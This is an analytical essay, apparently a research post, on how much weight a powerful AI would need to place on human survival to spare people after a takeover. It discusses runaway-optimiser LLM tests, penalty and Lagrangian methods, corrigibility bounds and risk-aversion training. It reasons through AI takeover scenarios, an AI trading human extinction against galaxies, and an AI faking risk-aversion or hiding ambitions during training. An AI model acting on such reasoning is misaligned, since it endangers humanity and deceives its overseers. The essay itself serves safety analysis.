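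Telling the models to balance the totals helped but didn't solve the problem. With that hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended one run with nearly balanced totals of 659 and 571, but GPT-4o mini abandoned one objective by the sixth step of another run and finished at 125 and 1,105.

A second simulation asked the models to keep two quantities near a target of 100, where too much was as bad as too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini did this for a while, then consumed ever larger amounts of one resource until that quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. With only one quantity to control, both models mostly succeeded. According to Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, models that start escalating like this usually don't recover.

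These results weaken the hope that diminishing returns or a built-in ceiling will protect humans. The models had been told about both and could act on them at first, but failed to keep doing so over a long run. The results also fit the commenter's toy model of an AI that shows some care in a quick answer and none across a long plan. A small goal that needs steady attention, such as maintaining shelters, could disappear as the second harvest did.

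But the goals came from the instructions, so the runs show how well the models followed a task, not the models' own preferences. The imbalance may come from copying, since a model that has just answered "10, 0" several times is most likely to answer "10, 0" again. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this among their explanations. They also suggest that training on a simple sum of rewards may teach models to favour extreme solutions, and propose training with diminishing returns instead. They published examples of failures but no overall scores, so the runs don't establish how common the failures were. Both models were small even for 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them.

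### Two curves that agree on Earth

No experiment on Earth, however well designed, can fully measure how much an AI values human survival. If an AI refused to let humanity die in exchange for a real gain, this would show that it values human survival more than that gain, but not how much more.

Suppose two AIs both expect to reach 4 billion galaxies. The first, the example AI, values everyone's survival at 8 million stars. The second would give up one part in 12,500 of whatever it can reach, which here is 320,000 galaxies.

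| What the AI gives up to spare everyone | Fixed amount | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| A year of world output | Spares humans | Spares humans |
| The whole Earth | Spares humans | Spares humans |
| The solar system | Spares humans | Spares humans |
| 8 million stars | Breaks even | Spares humans |
| A month's delay, about 7 billion stars at this scale | Kills humans | Spares humans |
| One galaxy | Kills humans | Spares humans |

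The two columns agree for every price that anyone could pay or withhold today, and they part at 8 million stars.

An experimenter might hope to do better by changing the stakes and watching whether the AI's sacrifice grows in proportion. Suppose that it does. An AI that can reach R might give up at most

A(R) = R/12,500

or it might give up at most

B(R) = R/12,500 or 8 million stars, whichever is less

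Both AIs would give up 80 kilowatts of a one-gigawatt datacentre, about 1.6 gigawatts if they controlled all the power humanity now uses, and 8 million stars if they had one galaxy. With 4 billion galaxies, A would give up 320,000 galaxies, while B would still give up 8 million stars, so A would give up 4 billion times as much as B.

Smoothing B's sharp corner, which may look contrived, would not help an experimenter distinguish B from A. If B were instead R/12,500 divided by (1 + R/G), where G is one galaxy, the sacrifice would level off gradually. At humanity's present power use, this smooth curve differs from A by about one part in 2×10^24.

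Measuring the slope precisely doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose careful tests put η at 1, give or take 0.05. The loss from delay grows as R^(1−η), so if the true value were 0.95, the loss would be 50 times larger at cosmic scale than at humanity's scale. This calculation assumes η is constant between those scales, which the tests couldn't establish.

Asking a model about a billion galaxies is as easy as asking about a kayak, so questions can cover scales that experiments can't. But the questions are hypothetical. People who say how much they would pay to protect birds don't have to pay it, and models that rate an outcome highly don't necessarily work harder to bring it about.

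Small tests are more informative when the AI fails them than when it passes. If a model lets people die for a trivial gain in a situation it takes to be real, then its weight on human survival in that situation is smaller than the gain, and far too small to justify a month's delay.

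## How large the weight must be

We can calculate how much an AI would have to be willing to give up to spare people, though no test on Earth can measure how much it would actually give up once billions of galaxies are at stake. We set the value of everything the AI could achieve for its other goals to 1 and assume for now that it values resources linearly. By the earlier decision rule, the AI spares people if its weight on their survival is at least the fraction of that total it loses by sparing them.

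### The weight in each case

| What sparing people involves | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| Keeping people only as uploads (Greenblatt's figure) | 10^-12 |
| A month's delay for a patient AI, at Ord's rate | 2×10^-11 |
| Preserving the Earth (Greenblatt's upper figure) | 10^-9 |
| One chance in a million of losing everything | 10^-6 |
| A month's delay for an AI that values things 1% less for each year of waiting | 8×10^-4 |
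| One chance in a thousand of losing everything | 10^-3 |
| Giving people a thousandth of the galaxies to grow into | 10^-3 |
| A takeover that is one percentage point less likely to succeed | 10^-2 |
| Pausing alone for a month in an even race with one rival | 1/3 |

In the last row, the AI's total is half of the universe, which it would have won by racing on, but it ends up with a third.

The example AI's 8 million stars are about 2×10^-14 of the stars in 4 billion galaxies, a share too small for any row of the table. The top three rows apply to a secure and patient AI, and a weight of one billionth is enough for all three. An AI that still has something to fear from people needs a weight thousands or millions of times larger.

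If several rows apply, their losses add up, so the largest one matters most. An AI that preserves the Earth and also accepts a one-in-a-million risk from the people on it needs a weight of 1.001×10^-6. Halving the delay would barely change that weight, but halving the risk would nearly halve it.

Mild diminishing returns hardly change the table. An AI with an η of 0.5 that loses a billionth of its resources loses half a billionth of its value. Diminishing returns helped people in the earlier example because a fixed weight remained a larger fraction of the AI's total value.

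Suppose someone is sure that the weight is positive but has no idea of its size, and spreads their belief evenly over the powers of ten from 10^-15 to 1. They should see an 80% chance that the weight is enough for uploads, 60% for a preserved Earth and 20% for a one-in-a-thousand risk. A tenfold error in the estimate of the delay would change each of these chances by only about seven percentage points. The range is arbitrary, and a lower starting point would reduce all three chances.

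Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research can be read in a similar way. He gives an 85% chance that an AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and perhaps 30 points of that are for a motivation larger than a thousandth. The remaining 55 points or so are for smaller motivations, which could be enough for a secure AI but would fail in the lower rows of the table. By his estimates, then, the most likely kind of AI spares people only if it is already secure.

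### Small risks to people

The rule so far has assumed that people certainly die if the AI does one thing and certainly live if it does another. More often, the AI will choose between a plan that is somewhat dangerous for people and a slightly more expensive plan that is safer. Suppose the safer plan costs a fraction ε of the AI's total and lowers the chance of human extinction by Δp. The AI gains w·Δp from the extra safety, so it pays only if

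w·Δp ≥ ε

An AI that puts a weight of 10^-6 on human survival would easily give up a billionth of its resources to save people from certain death. But it would keep that billionth if giving it up lowered the risk of extinction by less than one in a thousand. In general, an AI with weight w would give up a fraction ε of its resources only if this lowered the risk by at least ε/w.

| Weight | If safety costs 10^-12 | If safety costs 10^-9 |
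|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | One in a thousand | Only certain death |
| 10^-6 | One in a million | One in a thousand |
| 10^-3 | One in a billion | One in a million |

These neglected risks can add up. Suppose the AI with a weight of 10^-6 carries out a thousand projects near the Earth, each with a one-in-2,000 chance of killing everyone, and that making each one safe would take a billionth of its resources. It declines to do so every time. After the thousandth project, the chance that people are extinct is about 39%. The AI's choices are still consistent with its own values, because making all the projects safe would have taken 10^-6 of its resources, and avoiding a 39% chance of extinction is worth only 0.39×10^-6 of them to it.

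When the AI can buy as much safety as it likes, the weight determines how much risk remains. Suppose people are certain to die if it spends nothing, and each additional amount s that it spends cuts the risk by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Spending x leaves a risk of e^(−x/s). The AI stops when the next bit of safety is worth exactly what it costs, which happens when the remaining risk is

p = s/w

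If s is a billionth and w is a millionth, the AI leaves people with a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. If w is only two billionths, which is barely enough to make people worth protecting, the AI spends some resources on safety and stops with the risk still at one half. Reducing the risk to one in a million requires w to be a million times as large as s.

By the same formula, a race can require a much larger weight than the table shows. In the last row, the AI loses a third of its total by pausing, and the table assumes that the pause saves everyone. If the rival's factories would probably kill people anyway, and the pause raises people's chance of survival by only ten percentage points, the weight would have to be at least 3.3, which means the AI would have to care more about human survival than about everything else it could ever achieve.

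An AI's uncertainty about its own values can also help people. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that, after more thought, it would value human survival at a millionth of everything. Because extinction can't be undone, the AI has reason to act as though human survival were worth a hundred-millionth of everything, which is enough to preserve the Earth. This works only if the AI cares what it would conclude after more thought, and a firmly indifferent AI would not.

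### Penalties and shadow prices

Engineers have a similar problem when they want a system to do a job well without breaking a rule. They can treat the rule as a constraint, a condition that every acceptable solution must meet, or they can subtract a penalty from the system's score when it breaks the rule. A weight on human survival is a penalty for letting people die.

How large a penalty must be depends on the constraint's shadow price, the amount by which the score would improve if the constraint were loosened by one unit. Suppose the law limits a bakery to 100 kilograms of flour a day, and one more kilogram would earn it an extra $3, so the shadow price of flour is $3. A fine of $2 per extra kilogram won't keep the bakery within the limit, but a fine of $4 will. Mathematicians call the shadow price a Lagrange multiplier. For a class of convex problems (roughly, ones with a single valley),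 the mathematician Tadeusz Antczak shows that a penalty reproduces the solutions of the constrained problem when it exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier.

For an AI deciding whether to kill people, the shadow price of sparing them is what it could gain by not sparing them, which grows with the resources at stake. At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses less than two stars if one galaxy is at stake and about 7 billion stars if 4 billion galaxies are. A penalty of 8 million stars is far above the shadow price in the first case and far below it in the second.

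Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers of deep learning systems rely too much on fixed penalties. They point out that a penalty coefficient sets how a system trades one thing against another, not the level developers want it to reach. To find a good coefficient, developers often have to train the system repeatedly. In one case, it took seven training runs to find a coefficient that set at least half of a network's parameters to zero. The right coefficient also depends on the scale of the problem, so one that works for one problem rarely works for another.

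In some problems, no penalty coefficient gives the best allowed answer. One example is to minimize cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below some limit. If the limit is one half, the best allowed answer is x = π/6, and the shadow price there is about 0.58. But minimizing cos(x) + 0.58·sin(x) gives x = π/2, which exceeds the limit by as much as possible. Any coefficient below 1 gives that same answer, and any coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, which is much stricter than the limit requires.

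A linear AI choosing how much to leave to people would switch just as it does between peaches and apples, so no weight would make it leave them half of the Earth.

### Weights that adjust themselves

If the right penalty is unknown, a training process can look for it. In constrained reinforcement learning, a system tries to earn reward while keeping some measured cost, such as collisions, below a limit. The training process multiplies the cost by a coefficient λ and subtracts the result from the reward. After each round it updates the coefficient:

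new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − limit)

and λ never goes below zero. Suppose a robot may have 25 collisions per round and has 35. With a step size of 0.01, λ rises by 0.1, and collisions now hurt the robot's score more. If it then has only 15 collisions, λ falls by 0.1 and the robot can pay more attention to its task. Eventually λ should settle near the shadow price without anyone having to calculate it.

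Ramirez and colleagues show how much easier this can be. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed penalties they tried produced 70%, but the adjustable version did for step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. It also solved the cosine problem at every limit they tested, as long as they damped its updates enough.

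The drawback is that λ rises only after the system has broken the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that an agent may violate its constraints while learning if λ isn't yet large enough, and may learn too slowly if λ starts too high. In a test from *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021), a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering hazards. Two of the competing methods adjusted a multiplier, and both made mistakes while learning, whereas the paper's own method made none.

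The multiplier can also oscillate. It adds up past violations, so it lags behind the system's behaviour. It can still be too high long after the system has started respecting the limit, and too low when the system begins to break the limit again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced the oscillation by making the multiplier also respond to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that many existing methods still have oscillating multipliers and keep returning to behaviour that earns high reward at high risk.

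None of this would help after a takeover, because the update needs a measured violation and another round. A robot that collides too often gets a higher λ and tries again, but if an AI lets humanity die, raising λ afterward can't help humanity.

During training, developers update the system's values regardless of its preferences. Once the AI holds all the power, it would have to raise its own weight on human survival. By its current values that would be a mistake, because a higher weight would lead it to give up galaxies it would rather keep.

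Before a takeover, the updates could even make things worse, because λ falls when a system satisfies a constraint with room to spare, and it falls to zero if the constraint never limits what the system does. In most training tasks, an AI has nothing to gain by killing anyone, so a self-adjusting multiplier would shrink towards zero while the AI's record looked perfect. Training on harder cases would keep the multiplier positive, but only as high as those cases require. For a linear AI whose loss is a fixed fraction of the stakes, the shadow price grows by about 34 orders of magnitude between humanity's present power use and 4 billion galaxies, which is a larger safety margin than any developer would add by accident.

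An AI could avoid this problem if it treated human survival as a true constraint and recalculated how much survival should count against its other goals whenever its circumstances changed. But that would replace the weight with something closer to an absolute rule.

### Putting a ceiling on everything else

Developers could cap the value the AI can get from its other goals, as low-impact designs do, instead of making the weight larger. If that value can never exceed 1, any weight above 1 is enough to keep the AI from choosing an action certain to kill humanity, however large the universe is.

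Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds an AI's preferences in this way. His subject is corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down, but the same structure could protect human survival. He gives the AI five separate scores: for deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The task score can't exceed a bound B. Each score has a weight, from α₁ for deference to α₅ for the task, and Nayebi sets the gaps between them so that no task reward can justify breaking a safety rule. For irreversible effects, he requires

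α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)·α₅

The 2B is the full range of the task score, from −B to B, and c_min, which lies between −1 and 0, sets how small an impact penalty the rule can rely on. If that penalty is as small as a millionth, α₄ must be more than two million times B·α₅. So the ceiling doesn't remove the difficulty with small risks. A weight just above the AI's whole range protects people from certain death, but the AI could still accept a 50% chance of their deaths for a large enough gain.

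Nayebi proves that such an AI follows its safety rules in a single round if its scores are exact and its planner is perfect. If the AI has to learn the scores, or plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors and shrinks as the gaps get wider. This is a much better guarantee than a single learned reward gives, but it depends on the learned scores staying accurate, and accuracy on ordinary tasks may not carry over to the first days after a takeover.

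His guarantee is weaker for an AI that acts over many rounds. A bound on the reward in each round isn't a bound on the total, so breaking a rule once could pay off in thousands of later rounds. Suppose the AI counts each round as worth γ times the one before it. Nayebi's theorem then requires every safety margin to be larger than

2·B_max·γ/(1 − γ)

where B_max is the sum of the four safety weights and B·α₅. With γ at 0.99, this is 198 times B_max. But the margin for irreversible effects is always less than α₄, the smallest of the four safety weights, so it is less than a quarter of B_max. The condition can hold only if γ is below one ninth, which would make the next round worth less than a ninth of the present one. Wider gaps don't help, since they raise B_max too. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps automatically for AIs with γ close to 1, but the theorem as it stands doesn't cover patient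 agents. They might still behave well, but nobody has proved it.

A ceiling must also last. Nayebi would build the five scores into the AI and have every copy inherit them. He proves that if somebody tampers with the AI, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever break the rules. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which means deciding whether any given program will ever stop, and no program can do that in general. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible and could be useful for a test lasting thousands of words, but an AI that spreads through space may rebuild itself for billions of years.

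### Giving the AI what it can easily have

It may be possible to satisfy some of an AI's goals completely. If an AI mostly wants high scores on its tasks, or assurance that its developers will store its weights, people can easily give it these things. Satisfying such goals, called satiation, leaves the AI with less to gain from a takeover and lowers the weight on human survival that would be enough to protect people after one. If 99.9% of the AI's value comes from goals it can satisfy on Earth, more galaxies can increase only the remaining 0.1%. The weight needed to justify a month's delay then falls a thousandfold, to about 2×10^-14.

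The remaining thousandth could still lead the AI to kill everyone, because its choices depend mostly on its unsatisfied wishes, as with the weak linear goal in the earlier example. As long as a takeover might fail, fear of losing its comforts could hold the AI back. That fear disappears once failure is impossible, which is when people would depend on the human-protection term.

Developers also have to know what the AI wants. An AI with modest wishes has good reason to reveal them if it believes people will grant them, but an ambitious AI could describe the same modest wishes and keep quiet about the rest.

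### Risk aversion

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes training AIs so that additional resources are worth less and less to them, whatever they want the resources for. The proposal is mainly meant to prevent a takeover. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who co-wrote it, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in February 2026 that if the world economy is worth about a quadrillion dollars, and an AI that values every extra dollar equally has a 50% chance of seizing it, people would have to offer the AI more than $500 trillion to stop it from trying.

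The Forethought proposal gives the AI a utility of

1 − e^(−y/100)

where y is its wealth in dollars. This can never exceed 1. An AI with these preferences would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the whole universe. It would need about 10 cents a day to prefer cooperation to an even chance of taking over, as long as it thought that people were slightly more likely to pay it than its rebellion was to succeed.

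Risk aversion would also lower the required weight after a takeover. An AI with $10,000 has already reached all but about 4×10^-44 of its maximum utility. If it had galaxies, losing a few of them to delay would barely reduce its utility, so almost any positive weight on human survival would be enough to make it pause for a month. But outsiders would have little to offer an AI that rich.

The ceiling doesn't lower the weight needed in the rows of the table that concern risk. An AI that already has all it wants can still lose it, and avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything is worth a thousandth of its maximum utility. To spare people who posed that risk, it would need a weight of 10^-3. The risk might be smaller for this AI, because it would have to lose nearly all its dollars to be much worse off. A few probes sent to other stars might be enough of a reserve. But until it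 had that reserve, it might be more inclined to kill people than a less risk-averse AI, since no number of galaxies would make up for a slightly lower chance of keeping its first few hundred dollars.

Forethought acknowledges several ways the proposal could fail. An AI that is nearly certain to win has no reason to accept payment, since payment can't be more certain than victory. Forethought relies instead on deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could help with safety research before that point. An ambitious AI could also pretend to be risk-averse during training and drop the pretence later. And an AI could be risk-averse about payments but still want as many paperclips as possible, so Forethought recommends paying it with real resources that it could turn into paperclips.

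A large weight on human welfare could itself lead an AI to kill people if the AI is very risk-averse. Forethought describes an AI that wants only human welfare and is extremely averse to very bad outcomes. It might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse than extinction.

Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so risk aversion has to carry over from small gambles to enormous ones. To test this, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then gave it choices with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose a safe option labelled "Cooperate" 2% of the time. After training, it did so around 70% of the time with the two most successful methods,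 one of which was ordinary fine-tuning. The rate was 52% when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when they changed its internal activations directly. They found similar effects in four other small models.

Caution learned at one scale can therefore survive an extrapolation longer than the 34 orders of magnitude between humanity's power use and the reachable universe. But if a model cooperates 70% of the time and gambles otherwise, and its choices are independent, it has only about a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. Zhang and colleagues say that the effect isn't yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. They also tested small models by having them choose between options, which is very different from testing a capable AI that believes it can really win.

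If the training worked, the preference would probably be stable. Forethought notes that an agent with this utility function satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for consistent choices between gambles. Nobody could exploit the agent through a series of trades, so it would have no obvious reason to abandon its caution.

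### Absolute priority

An AI that gave human survival absolute priority would never let people die in exchange for any gain, even galaxies. It would rank futures by the chance that people survive and consider its other goals only to break ties. This amounts to giving survival an infinite weight.

An AI that gives human survival absolute priority violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Continuity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer some gamble between A and C to B, provided the chance of A is high enough. Let A be a future in which people live and the AI has 4 billion galaxies. In B, people live and the AI has one star, and in C, people die and the AI gets everything. The AI prefers A to B and B to C, but every gamble between A and C includes some chance that people die. It therefore prefers B to all of these gambles, even one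 with a one in 10^100 chance of C, and no finite weight on human survival can represent that preference.

In practice, two options are almost never tied on human survival, because nearly every use of matter makes it very slightly more or less likely. An AI that gave survival absolute priority would turn all its galaxies into shelters, guards and research on threats to humans, and never build a telescope for its own sake. It might also keep people indoors for their safety. Their autonomy would have no protection unless it had absolute priority too, and then the AI would have to decide which came first.

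A very large finite weight leads to nearly the same behaviour. By the rule for small risks, an AI gives up everything else if that lowers the risk of extinction by 1/w. With a weight of 1,000, it would give up everything else to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk, and with a weight of a billion, to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Developers who want an AI to protect people and still get other things done would have to avoid weights that are too large as well as too small.

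*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) defends a different kind of absolute rule, which forbids certain acts no matter how much value they would produce. Barrington argues that an AI attempting mass murder might be right that this would do the most good, but is much more likely to be badly misaligned. His rule would also stop an AI from replacing humans with a far larger number of other beings. The AI wouldn't have to spend every galaxy on reducing distant dangers, because the rule only requires it not to kill people itself.

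But the rule still has to cover acts that might kill people, so it needs a threshold somewhere between the slightest chance of death and certainty. If it forbade every act with any chance of killing someone, the AI could do almost nothing, and if it forbade only certain death, the AI could do things that are 99% likely to kill everyone.

One option is to let the rule give way when enough is at stake, as moderate deontologists do. Continuity then holds again, but the rule works like a fixed weight, which large enough stakes can override.

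Another way is to allow any act whose risk to people is below some limit, such as one in a billion. This also restores continuity, because a gamble with a small enough chance of disaster becomes acceptable. But if the limit applies to each act separately, an AI that takes a billion such risks has about a 63% chance of killing everyone. It would also have no reason to reduce any risk already under the limit, even if doing so took almost no resources.

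The AI could instead have one limit on the total risk to people from everything it ever does. That breaks a different axiom, independence, under which adding the same unrelated danger to two options should not change which one the AI prefers. Suppose the limit is one in a million, and the AI can have one galaxy with no risk to people or two galaxies with a risk of 0.9 in a million. It takes two. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the AI gets this choice or people face an unavoidable danger of 1.2 in a million. Choosing two galaxies would bring the total risk to 1.05 in a million (half of 0.9 plus half of 1.2), which is over the limit, so it takes one.

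A limit on total risk, unlike a fixed weight, would leave people no more likely to die when 4 billion galaxies were at stake than when one was. The AI would use up its whole allowance of risk, since more risk means more galaxies, and would treat the last bit of that allowance as worth a specific number of stars. That number, the constraint's shadow price, would rise as the AI's reach grew. But people's safety would still depend on the AI's own estimate of the risk. If it underestimated the danger a thousandfold, a limit of one in a million would allow a risk of one in a thousand, and an AI that wants more galaxies gains by accepting low estimates.
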